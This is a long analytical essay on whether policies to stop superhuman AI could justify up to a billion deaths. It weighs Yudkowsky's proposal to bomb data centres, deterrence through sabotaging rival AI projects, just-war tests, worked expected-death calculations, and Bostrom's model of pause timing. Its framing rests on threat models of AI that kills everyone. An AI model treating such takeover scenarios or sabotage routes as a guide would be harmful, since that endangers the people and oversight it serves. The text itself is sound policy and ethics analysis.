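A government can check its reasoning in ways that an individual cannot. It can ask hostile experts to look for mistakes, and courts or voters may be able to stop it. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that institutions often keep errors under control without requiring anyone to be especially rational. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, even though rival researchers might have dropped it, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers.

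Armstrong thought that this protection was weakest for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three categories. His example was scientists who altered flu viruses in ways that risked a disastrous escape. When critics challenged them, they relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Those procedures had worked for ordinary research, but nobody had designed them for a small chance of an enormous disaster. There is also little data on such disasters, so experts' conclusions depend heavily on which model they use.

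A state that considered killing to prevent superhuman AI would face the same difficulty, because its reviewers would have no past AI catastrophes to test the forecast against. India's sterilisation campaign had a bureaucracy behind it, but officials still acted on a bad prediction. Review probably makes governments more reliable than lone individuals, but it helps least with the forecast this policy would depend on.

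States can also be unilateralists. Bostrom and colleagues observe that when there is no international law on a matter, deferring to national laws leaves the decision to whichever nation is keenest to act. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. If each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it had to attack another country to stop superhuman AI, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would attack would be 37 percent. If an attack required five of the nine to agree, the chance would fall to about 1 in 30,000. Requiring agreement would give much less protection among allies that share intelligence and advisers, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

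Requiring agreement also gives more power to whoever gets a vote. In their 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues worried that their principle might help already powerful groups coordinate. Their example was mafia bosses whose cartel would fall apart if they were quicker to act alone. They also described a case in which two of the three parties able to act are in favour, while almost all of the millions affected are against. A policy that might kill a billion people could easily be such a case, because the governments able to carry it out could approve it even if most of the likely victims lived in other countries.

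## 2023–2025: proposals to enforce a ban on superhuman AI by military force

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He published his own proposal in TIME magazine on 29 March, arguing that governments should be ready to bomb data centres. It reached many people who had never heard of him.

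### What the article proposed

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce the most powerful AI systems. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used for training, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. Militaries would not be exempt. If the United States went first, it would have to show China that it was trying to prevent the technology rather than gain an advantage from it.

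Most of the controversy was about enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the others should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He argued that nuclear-armed members of the alliance should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

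Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the nuclear war his measures were likely to cause. Other readers thought he wanted to use nuclear weapons on data centres. He denied this on 31 March. He said the allies would attack with conventional weapons, and the nuclear risk was that the other country might retaliate. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

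Yudkowsky's reply addresses the claim that he wanted a nuclear first strike, but not Vice's complaint, since a retaliatory exchange could kill as many people as any other nuclear war. One reader of the version he republished online thought he had invited the misunderstanding. The reader argued that if everyone's life was at stake, he should have taken more care over how people normally interpret talk of nuclear war. Three years later, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira debated the wording with John Alioto, an AI engineer. Alioto considered it violent rhetoric and Shapira did not.

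Calling the plan a treaty also leaves out the threat to countries that don't sign it. In an online discussion named after the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter defended an international treaty "with teeth". Another answered that Yudkowsky was proposing attacks on any country that built AI above a certain level, whether or not it had signed.

Yudkowsky accepted that it was unusual to enforce a ban on countries that had not agreed to it. Most treaties, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bind only the countries that join them. But he thought a plan that needed every country's consent had no chance. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent for striking a country outside the agreement. He did not expect governments to adopt his proposal, and he expected everyone to die as a result.

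### "How many people are allowed to die?"

Someone on Twitter then noted that Yudkowsky had alluded to nuclear risk and asked him how many people are allowed to die to prevent AGI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can, and Yudkowsky expects it to lead to superhuman AI.) He gave no number and asked only for enough survivors to keep the species going, since it might then still reach the stars. He later deleted the reply because he worried that some people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike.

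Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who is now one of the movement's harshest critics, wrote the Truthdig essay that preserved the answer. Torres sees it as the natural result of caring about humanity's "longterm potential" in space. On this view, even if a nuclear war killed most of humanity, the survivors could rebuild civilisation and continue towards that future, but nobody would survive a hostile AI. Torres cites a study in which about 3 billion people survive a war between the United States and Russia, and sarcastically calls the number "reassuring".

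Yudkowsky's remark about the stars supports Torres's reading. His article in TIME supports it less, because there he wrote mostly about people alive now, including a girl called Nina who had just lost her first tooth. Someone who gave no weight to unborn people could also prefer a war with 3 billion survivors to an event that killed everyone.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was answering a hypothetical question. He made a point of answering such questions even when they seemed designed to embarrass him. If the only choices are extinction and a disaster that leaves survivors, almost everyone would choose the disaster. A person can say so without wanting either outcome, just as a doctor can say that losing a leg is better than dying without wanting to amputate one.

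This defends the ranking well, but the question was how many people are "allowed" to die, which sounds like a question about policy. An answer would have to address how likely extinction was and whether anything less terrible would prevent it. One online critic agreed that nuclear devastation would be better if AI were certain to kill everyone, but disputed that this was certain. The critic argued that scientists have a well-tested theory of how a disease like smallpox spreads, but no comparable theory of how superhuman AI would behave.

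A remark Yudkowsky had made the month before the article strengthened the suspicion. On Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, he explained why he saw little hope in politics by asking how the world could ever reach the point where the United States and China signed a treaty to "both use nuclear weapons against Russia" if Russia built too large a GPU cluster. He was describing how far away an effective ban seemed, and he had no plan for achieving one. Still, he was imagining a world that had solved the problem, where the ban's supporters were prepared to use nuclear weapons first. In his statement of 31 March, he rejected using nuclear weapons first, which amounts to a retraction, although he didn't mention the podcast.

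### Threatening a war and preferring one

Some of the same defenders called the proposal deterrence. A government that threatens to bomb a data centre mainly hopes that nobody will build it. It might rank the possible outcomes in this order:

1. Nobody builds the data centre.
2. Somebody builds it, and the allies destroy it without a wider war.
3. The strike leads to a nuclear war that some people survive.
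4. The data centre produces a superhuman AI that kills everyone.

This government prefers peace to nuclear war, and nuclear war to extinction. It makes the threat to bring about the first of the four outcomes. A government that ranked nuclear war last could make the same threat as a bluff. The TIME article describes a sincere threat, since it calls for the allies to be willing to strike, not just to say that they are.

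Some numbers show how much a credible threat can matter. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022), in the journal *Nature Food*, estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill more than 5 billion people. About 360 million would die in the attacks. Most of the others would starve over the next two years, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other climate modellers expect much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere, so the real toll could be far lower. (Whether such a war stays under the billion threshold therefore depends on whether the threshold counts famine.)

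The other numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose a strike on a nuclear-armed country always destroys its target but has a 2 percent chance of starting a war that kills 5 billion people. The country has a 50 percent chance of building the data centre if it doubts the allies will attack, and a 5 percent chance if it is sure they will.

| Allies' policy | Chance the country defies the ban | Chance of nuclear war | Expected war deaths | Chance the data centre survives |
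|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never strike | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Strike, but give no clear warning | 50% | 1% | 50 million | 0 |
| Strike, and give a clear warning | 5% | 0.1% | 5 million | 0 |

Yudkowsky argued in his statement of 31 March that if the allies are going to strike anyway, a clear warning prevents nine-tenths of the expected deaths. He imagined Russia building a cluster, believing that its nuclear weapons would protect it, while Britain, America and China had privately decided that they had to destroy the cluster regardless. This could lead to a war that everyone would have avoided if Russia had known. He blamed the start of both world wars on this kind of uncertainty. He also pointed out that the allies should be explicit even if they were wrong about AI. His argument is therefore a good one for announcing a decision to strike, but it can't show that the decision is right.

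If the country ignores the warning, the average of 5 million deaths no longer applies. The allies now face a strike with an expected toll of 100 million deaths, which is 2 percent of 5 billion. They can go ahead, or back down and show other countries that the warning was empty. Bertrand Russell's ultimatum had the same difficulty. A policy's expected death toll can look low because the threat will probably work, even when carrying out the threat looks terrible.

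The American philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that if sincerely intending to retaliate is the only way to prevent a nuclear attack, it may be right to form that intention, even though retaliating would be wrong once deterrence had failed. Many deontologists reject this because they think it is wrong to intend a wrongful killing, even on a condition that one hopes will never arise. Their objection applies less directly to an airstrike on a data centre, because the allies would not intend to kill civilians, though they would knowingly risk a war in which billions of them died.

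In a postscript on 30 March, Yudkowsky distinguished lawful force from unlawful force. He also wrote that threatening force and never having to use it was "not very morally distinct" from using it. He thought supporters of a treaty should admit that it may require war or sanctions that starve families. He associated this attitude with the novelist Robert Heinlein and contrasted it with that of George Orwell, who he thought would care more about how many people actually died. He said both had a point.

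If threatening a strike is nearly the same as carrying it out, his defenders can't excuse the policy by saying that the threat would probably work, though they can still say that he doesn't want the war. Following the same reasoning, one commenter on the republished article wrote that anyone who wants an effective treaty has to support violent enforcement if diplomacy fails. The commenter wouldn't bomb a data centre even on a government's orders, so wouldn't ask the government to do it, and had signed none of the letters.

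Yudkowsky's example about Russia also went further than the article. He wrote that if the allies came to believe that large training runs carried "some risk" of wiping out humanity, they would not let Russia proceed, even if it was certain to answer a strike with nuclear weapons. Russia might use only a few, but if its answer was certain to start the war that Xia and colleagues modelled, the strike would kill about 61 percent of a population of 8.2 billion. Counting only people alive today, the strike would then save lives on average only if the data centre had more than a 61 percent chance of causing extinction, which is a stricter condition than "some risk".

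### From a magazine article to a draft treaty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a more detailed version of the proposal. Their treaty would put powerful AI chips under international supervision. Nobody knows exactly how much computing power is dangerous, so the book suggests a low limit on unsupervised hardware, equal to eight of the best GPUs from 2024. The treaty would also ban publishing research on more efficient ways to build AI, because a better method could make a small cluster as dangerous as a large one.

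Yudkowsky and Soares treat force more carefully than Yudkowsky did in TIME. They write that if a country outside the treaty starts a dangerous project, the treaty's members should first tell it that they are afraid, ask it to stop, and offer to let it join on equal terms. The members should then warn that they will destroy the data centre by sabotage, cyberattack or conventional bombing, and explain that they are acting out of fear for their own lives and have no wish to dominate the country. Yudkowsky and Soares kept the most controversial part of the proposal, that members should go ahead even if the country threatens to retaliate with nuclear weapons, because superhuman AI could kill more people than those weapons could.

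In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think went into GPT-4, and requires inspectors to monitor any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. The training limit would stop much more than attempts to build superhuman AI, but the draft justifies this on the grounds that researchers keep finding ways to train the same system with less computation.

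The draft calls military enforcement "protective action". A member may take it on credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superhuman AI or is about to. The options range from cyberattacks and seizing chips to destroying a facility. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency, members must try measures such as sanctions first. They must limit harm to civilians, and they may not use the action as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. A member that attacks must also explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop.

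These rules would remove several ways a strike could grow into a war. A country that knows exactly what its attacker wants can end the attack by complying. Members also promise in advance not to treat a proper protective action as aggression, which matters if the violation happens in China or the United States. But a country that never joined has not made this promise, and it may see only foreign aircraft bombing its territory. The exception for emergencies is another weakness, because people who think superhuman AI could arrive suddenly are likely to see most violations as emergencies.

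Neither the book nor the draft sets a maximum number of deaths. The draft's proportionality requirement comes closest, but on its own it could permit almost anything if members believe the alternative is extinction. The rules about civilians, sanctions and war aims would restrain members more, since those still apply when the stakes are enormous.

### Deterrence without a ban

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how countries might threaten each other's data centres without agreeing on any ban. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one country were about to build superhuman AI, its rivals would fear that the country would dominate them or lose control of the system. Either fear would give them a reason to sabotage the project before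 it was finished. If every country knew this, none would expect to succeed by racing to build superhuman AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War arrangement in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. They think this situation already nearly exists, because large AI projects are easy to find and damage. A rival could start by spying on a project and secretly sabotaging its training runs. If that failed, it could launch a cyberattack on the power supply, and later bomb the data centre. To keep a crisis under control, they recommend that countries make clear how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

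This plan requires much less of governments than a treaty does, since the United States and China don't have to trust each other. Yudkowsky wants to stop superhuman AI everywhere, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* mainly aims to stop any one country from gaining a decisive lead, and it recommends that the United States keep competing in AI.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has a serious flaw. During the Cold War, a country unsure whether it was under attack could wait, because its submarines would survive and could retaliate. A country that relies on sabotage must act before its rival has a superhuman AI that can protect itself. It may not know how close that moment is, so it has a reason to attack early and on weak evidence. The rival, expecting this, has a reason to hide its project or put it underground, which makes the evidence even weaker.

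There is also no agreed limit for a country to stay within. AI improves through many small steps, and a government could see almost any of them as the start of a bid for dominance. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors can count chips and compare the total with a limit both sides accepted beforehand. Without a treaty, each nuclear-armed country judges the threat alone, which makes a mistaken attack by the most alarmed one more likely (the unilateralist's curse).

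### Just cause and last resort

Philosophers and lawyers have long judged whether a war is just by a set of tests, including whether the attacker has a just cause, whether force is the last resort, whether the good it does is proportionate to the harm, and whether it has a reasonable chance of success. An attack has to pass all of them, so even an enormous benefit can't justify it if the attacker skipped diplomacy.

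The usual just cause for war is defence against an attack. The United Nations Charter lets a state defend itself if an armed attack occurs, and building a data centre is not an armed attack. Michael Walzer also allowed a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. A country that was building superhuman AI might meet the last two conditions. But it probably wouldn't intend to hurt anyone, and its leaders might believe that the system was safe.

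Supporters of a strike therefore have to argue that recklessness can also be a just cause. One reader of the TIME article defended this view with an analogy in which the United States is developing a virus that kills everyone it infects. The American government insists that the virus will harm only terrorists, but many leading biologists think its safeguards are hopeless. The reader argued that other countries would be entitled to attack the laboratory if diplomacy failed.

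Many people would agree, so a lack of hostile intent doesn't seem to settle the question. But the example assumes that the virus kills everyone it infects, while people dispute whether superhuman AI would be that deadly. Scientists could test the virus on animals, but nobody has a superhuman AI to test. Governments have also gone to war over dangers that didn't exist. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction, which inspectors afterwards failed to find.

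Someone asked readers of the article whether they would support bombing an American data centre if China and Russia adopted the ban and the United States refused. One American said yes, even if the data centre was in a populated area and many people died. That answer is at least consistent, whereas a person who would let America bomb Russia but not the reverse is defending a national interest rather than a rule that protects humanity.

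Large data centres take months or years to build and use a great deal of electricity, so other countries would usually have time to negotiate or impose sanctions before a site was ready. This makes the test of last resort easier to apply. That would change if a small, hidden cluster became powerful enough to be dangerous, which is why the book and the draft also propose restricting research.

Whether force is a last resort also depends on what the attackers have done at home. A government that lets its own companies race towards superhuman AI can't honestly claim that it has no choice but to bomb a foreign data centre, since it could reduce the same danger by passing a law. Under the treaty proposals, the members would have stopped their own companies first. *Superintelligence Strategy* sets no such condition, so a country could sabotage a foreign project while continuing with its own.

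### Proportionality: a worked example

To judge whether a strike is proportionate, the attackers have to compare the lives it might save with the deaths it might cause. The strike itself could kill few people. Israel's attack on the Osirak nuclear reactor killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Nearly all the expected deaths come from the chance that a strike leads to nuclear war.

Let *w* be the chance that the strike leads to a war that kills 5 billion people, the estimate by Xia and colleagues. Let *a* be the chance that this data centre would produce a superhuman AI if the allies left it alone, *x* the chance that such an AI would kill everyone, and *s* the chance that the strike prevents this for good. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive now, the strike saves more lives than it costs, on average, if

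8.2 billion × *a* × *x* × *s* > 5 billion × *w*.

Nobody knows *a*, *s* or *w*. This calculation uses assumed values of 10 percent for *a*, because most projects fail or take longer than planned, and 50 percent for *s*, because the country might rebuild somewhere else. The strike then saves 410 million lives multiplied by *x*. The next table shows, for several values of *w*, how likely the AI would have to be to kill everyone.

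| Assumed chance that the strike starts the war | Expected war deaths | AI must be this likely to kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25 million | 6% |
| 1% | 50 million | 12% |
| 2% | 100 million | 24% |
| 5% | 250 million | 61% |
| 10% | 500 million | no probability is high enough |

On these assumptions, even someone who is certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone should reject the strike if it has more than about an 8 percent chance of starting the war. The billion threshold doesn't reflect this, because every expected toll in the table is below a billion, including the one for a strike that even this certainty could not justify. Anyone who accepts "some risk of nuclear exchange" therefore has to say how much risk they accept and how likely the data centre was to produce superhuman AI.

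The result depends heavily on *a*. If the allies knew that the data centre would produce superhuman AI (*a* = 100 percent), each figure in the last column would be a tenth as large. A strike with a 10 percent chance of starting the war would then be worth it, on average, if the AI had more than a 12 percent chance of killing everyone. Good intelligence about the data centre could therefore affect the decision more than the debate over whether AI is dangerous.

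In another discussion of the article, also called *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, two commenters argued about these probabilities. One put the risk of extinction at about 1 percent and thought that almost everyone who agreed would find Yudkowsky's proposals "deranged", while people who put it at 50 percent or more would all want to ban the machines. The other replied that 1 percent of 8 billion people is 80 million, enough to justify decades of safety research. They could both be right, because safety research doesn't carry a strike's risk of starting the war. The 80 million is the expected death toll if somebody is certain to build superhuman AI. Under the assumptions above, a single strike would prevent only a twentieth of those expected deaths, or about 4 million, far fewer than the 100 million expected from a 2 percent chance of starting the war.

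Counting unborn people would make the strike easier to justify, as it did for the policies in the earlier section on extinction. But a nuclear war would also affect later generations. Some people think a nuclear war would reset the danger from AI by destroying the chip industry, but Yudkowsky guessed in the Bankless interview that any civilisation that arose after such a catastrophe would probably end up in the same trap.

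### Whether a strike would work

Yudkowsky chose Osirak as his precedent partly because he thought the attack had worked. Without it, he wrote, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, disputes this in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making material for bombs, and that the attack increased the danger by persuading Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret weapons programme. The programme was making progress when the Gulf War of 1991 interrupted it.

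The same could happen with AI. Bombs can destroy chips and buildings, but the people who know how to train the AI may survive, and they can keep copies of their work elsewhere. A country that has lost one data centre may become more determined to build another, and may hide it better. In some ways AI would be easier to stop than a nuclear programme, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. If the treaty countries controlled those companies, one attack could set a small country back by years, but it would do much less to a country that could make its own chips.

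A strike is unlikely to prevent superhuman AI without a wider ban. If ten other projects are under way, destroying one leaves the others with less competition, so the expected number of lives saved falls towards zero while the risk of war stays the same. If the major powers have already shut down their own projects, the remaining one may be the only way superhuman AI could arrive soon, and destroying that project could cause a long delay. A strike under the proposals by Yudkowsky and MIRI therefore does better on this test than one by a government acting alone, but only once the United States and China have been persuaded to stop, which is the hardest part.

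## 2025–2026: whether a long pause would itself cost a billion lives

If every country agreed to stop work on superhuman AI, nobody would have to bomb data centres to enforce the ban. About 170,000 people would still die each day, mostly from disease and old age. If superhuman AI would have saved them, their deaths count against the ban, and a long enough ban could lead to a billion deaths even without violence.

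Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument. His earlier work depended on the value of future generations, but here he takes a person-affecting view and asks only what would be best for people already alive. He compares building superhuman AI to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of a heart condition.

### Bostrom's model

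In the simplest version, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superhuman AI goes well, Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Let *x* be the chance that it goes badly. Launching the AI now, rather than never, increases life expectancy if

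(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. Most of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would drop to 33 percent.

A government could also wait for AI to become safer. In the next version of the model, safety research reduces the risk by the same proportion every year. Let *p* be the risk today and *r* the rate at which it falls (a fall of a tenth each year makes *r* about 0.105). The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before superhuman AI, or 1/40, and *m*₁ after it, or 1/1,400. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

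*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or immediately if the result is zero or less. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research gives people a better chance of reaching the long life than another year of ordinary deaths takes away.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
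| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The best delays are shorter than many people who fear AI would expect. If AI launched now would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and research cuts that chance by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the chance would still be 19 percent. After that, more people would die waiting, and so miss their chance of a very long life, than the extra research would save.

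The results change a great deal with assumptions that have little to do with AI, so Bostrom's advice not to dwell on the specific numbers seems wise. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, the basic model favours an immediate launch. If people value each year of life 3 percent less for every year they have to wait for it, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superhuman AI is also twice as good as life today, an immediate launch is best again, and if people moderately dislike gambling with their lifespans, the best delay becomes 4.4 years.

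He puts more weight on when a pause should happen. Researchers would probably learn most about safety once they had the finished system to test, so a short pause then could be worth more than a long one now. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, superhuman AI is five years away and has a 20 percent risk, and the best plan is to build it as fast as possible and then wait about 16 months before using it widely. About 80 million people would die during those months, far fewer than a billion.

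Bostrom says his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, still reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls that position abhorrent. He is 58 and thinks AI might kill him before he is 65. On Bostrom's account, older people should generally want superhuman AI sooner than younger people do, because they have less time to wait, but this assumes they care mainly about their own survival.

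An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes that the model could use the share of humanity expected to die instead of the chance that everyone dies. A commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* pointed out that if AI were certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each, the average would be 42 years. That is better than 40, so the simplest model favours a launch that kills about eight billion people. Bostrom replied that the simple model only shows when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable, and that it leaves out how the benefits are distributed. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it means the 97 percent figure doesn't determine whether a launch would be right.

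### Barnett's case against delay

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate most work with AI, welcomed the paper and went further than Bostrom. He objects to the argument for delaying AI because so many future people are at stake. If there could be more than 10²³ of them and each matters as much as someone alive today, everyone now living counts for almost nothing in the calculation. Barnett calls this "a ghastly moral stance" and says he would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous than he does.

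A longtermist can answer that each person alive today still counts as much as anyone else when future people are added to the calculation. But Barnett is right that the interests of the living would then almost never change the decision, and many people will find that unacceptable.

He admits that his case for faster AI depends largely on the risk being low. Rejecting longtermism is therefore not enough to defeat the case for a pause, because superhuman AI could also kill the people he wants to cure.

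### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks a policy of counting only living people would probably end humanity. In a 2025 discussion, he described people who would slow AI down only if each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. That threshold makes some sense if only living people count, since a little under 1 percent of them die each year. But a society that accepted a 1 percent risk of extinction every year would have a 63 percent chance of dying out within a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

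Another commenter replied that people who wanted to live for a thousand years would take one large gamble on AI rather than keep taking such risks. If it succeeded, they would have little reason to take another. That is a good reply to the 63 percent figure, because Bostrom's model also has only one launch.

Habryka made a different argument in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Every earlier generation was also going to die, and he thinks that if they had followed the paper's reasoning, they would have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom's defenders could reply that no earlier generation had a technology with a realistic chance of curing ageing. But people in the past believed in elixirs of life, and nothing in the model distinguishes a sound belief of this kind from a mistaken one. A generation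 that gambled on a mistaken belief would also take away every later generation's chance to do better.

### What living people care about

Habryka also complains that Bostrom's model leaves out much of what living people want. The model counts how long they live and how good their lives are, but a person-affecting view can also include their wishes for their children or for humanity to continue. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected that Bostrom had combined a person-affecting view with a very narrow idea of what is good for people. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but said he was examining one part of ethics at a time and would not defend this view as the whole truth.

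Habryka suggested asking any politician how bad it would be if everybody became infertile but lived out happy lives. He is confident that nearly all of them would call it a catastrophe, even though it would not shorten anyone's life. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future, and often leave later generations with large debts.

Another commenter cited a 2019 survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, which found that most people do not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. More people did when asked to think about the long-term consequences. This suggests that people care about humanity's future, but it does not show how many years of their own lives they would give up for it.

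Bostrom's results would change greatly if people were willing to make even a modest sacrifice for future generations. One commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* adjusted Bostrom's basic model by supposing that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for this purpose. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the adjustment lengthens the best delay from eight months to nearly 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 19 percent to 6 percent. A person who cares even a little about humanity's survival could therefore support a long pause without counting 10²³ future people.

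### Now or never

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the choice between gambling on superhuman AI now and never having its benefits. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book, they write that it would be a tragedy if humanity never built minds smarter than its own, but they want people to take the time to do it safely. Meanwhile, medical researchers could keep working on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, with help from AI systems built only for medicine. People who are dying now could have their brains preserved, in the hope that doctors can revive them later.

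Nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain, and few people have chosen preservation. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods already preserve enough of the brain, but he regards the social obstacles as formidable. Ordinary medicine is a safer basis for the argument. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would mean far fewer deaths during a long pause. In his example, if people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would bring at today's rate of decline.

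Bostrom did not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and several readers thought this was a serious omission. In the 2025 discussion, a commenter proposed spending the AI companies' research money on longevity instead. Habryka doubted this would work as well, because he thinks humanity is bad at turning money into medical progress on demand. If he is right, the alternatives would reduce the number of deaths from a pause but not prevent them all.

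Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, more simply, that superhuman AI would kill the sick people it was supposed to save. Anyone who shares their forecast has no reason to blame a pause for the deaths that occur during it.

### When a pause would cost a billion lives

In the 2025 discussion, Habryka posted a ChatGPT-generated table of how many people alive today would be dead after each decade. Most of its figures are too high. The next table compares them with rough totals based on the United Nations' 2024 population projections, in which yearly deaths rise from about 62 million now to about 80 million in the mid-2040s. The totals leave out people born after the pause begins.

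| Length of pause | Deaths in Habryka's table | Deaths based on UN projections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.65 billion | 0.6 billion |
| 20 years | 2.0 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 30 years | 4.0 billion | 2.2 billion |
| 40 years | 6.1 billion | 3.1 billion |
| 50 years | 7.1 billion | 4.1 billion |

ChatGPT's estimate that 74 percent of today's population would be dead in 40 years is mistaken, as the world's age structure shows. Half of all people are younger than about 31. They will be under 71 by then, and most of them should still be alive.

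On the UN figures, about a billion of the people now alive will die within 15 years. Habryka's table implies it would take 12 or 13 years. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, held constant, would add up to a billion in about 16 years, but that count includes people born during the pause.

These are all the deaths that would happen during a pause, including those it would not cause. Even without a pause, AI might not prevent fatal accidents or wars, and the cures might not reach everyone. AI would also have killed some of the people who died during the pause. The next table shows how long a pause would have to last to cause a billion deaths on average.

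| Share of deaths that safe AI would prevent | Chance that AI would kill everyone | Years until the pause costs a billion lives |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 15 |
| All | 20% | 19 |
| Half | 0 | 28 |
| Half | 20% | 34 |
| A quarter | 0 | 49 |
| All | 95% | never |

In the last row, even a permanent ban would deprive only about 410 million people now alive of their chance of a cure, because AI would probably have killed the others anyway. Someone nearly certain that AI means extinction can therefore support a pause of any length without reaching the threshold of a billion deaths. For someone who puts the risk at 20 percent, a pause may reach that threshold within two decades.

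If cures come years after superhuman AI, the deaths caused by a pause happen later but are no fewer, unless researchers use the pause to get the treatments ready sooner. Suppose doctors need ten years after superhuman AI arrives to test the treatments and supply them worldwide. Of the people who die during a 15-year pause, only those who die in the last five years, roughly 350 million, would have been saved without it. But if doctors still need ten years once the pause ends, everyone who dies in that decade would also have been saved without the pause, which brings the total to about 1.1 billion.

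The deaths during a pause have to be weighed against the lives it saves by reducing the risk of extinction. The earlier formula for a policy that kills people applies here, with the deaths during the pause in place of the killings. If AI would prevent every ordinary death, a ten-year pause would lead to about 630 million deaths. It would save more people than that only if it cut the risk of extinction from 20 percent to below about 13 percent. If the risk started at 5 percent, even eliminating it would not save enough people to offset the deaths. One participant in the 2025 discussion thought that a delay of about ten years probably made sense even if only people already alive counted, especially if researchers used weaker AI systems in the meantime to reduce deaths.

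### Whether these deaths are like killings

A consequentialist can use the same formula to evaluate a pause and a massacre. Most people would say that a government that bans AI has not killed the people who later die of cancer, even if AI would have cured them. Anyone who says this needs a reason to treat those deaths differently from deaths in a massacre.

In a 1989 article on doing and allowing harm, the American philosopher Warren Quinn gave one of the best arguments that killing is harder to justify than letting die. He argued that if other people could kill you whenever this did more good than harm, your body and your life would not really belong to you, but would be resources that anybody could use for the general benefit. A person who fails to rescue you does not claim that kind of control over you. Quinn could therefore hold his view while accepting that being killed is no worse for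 the victim than being left to die.

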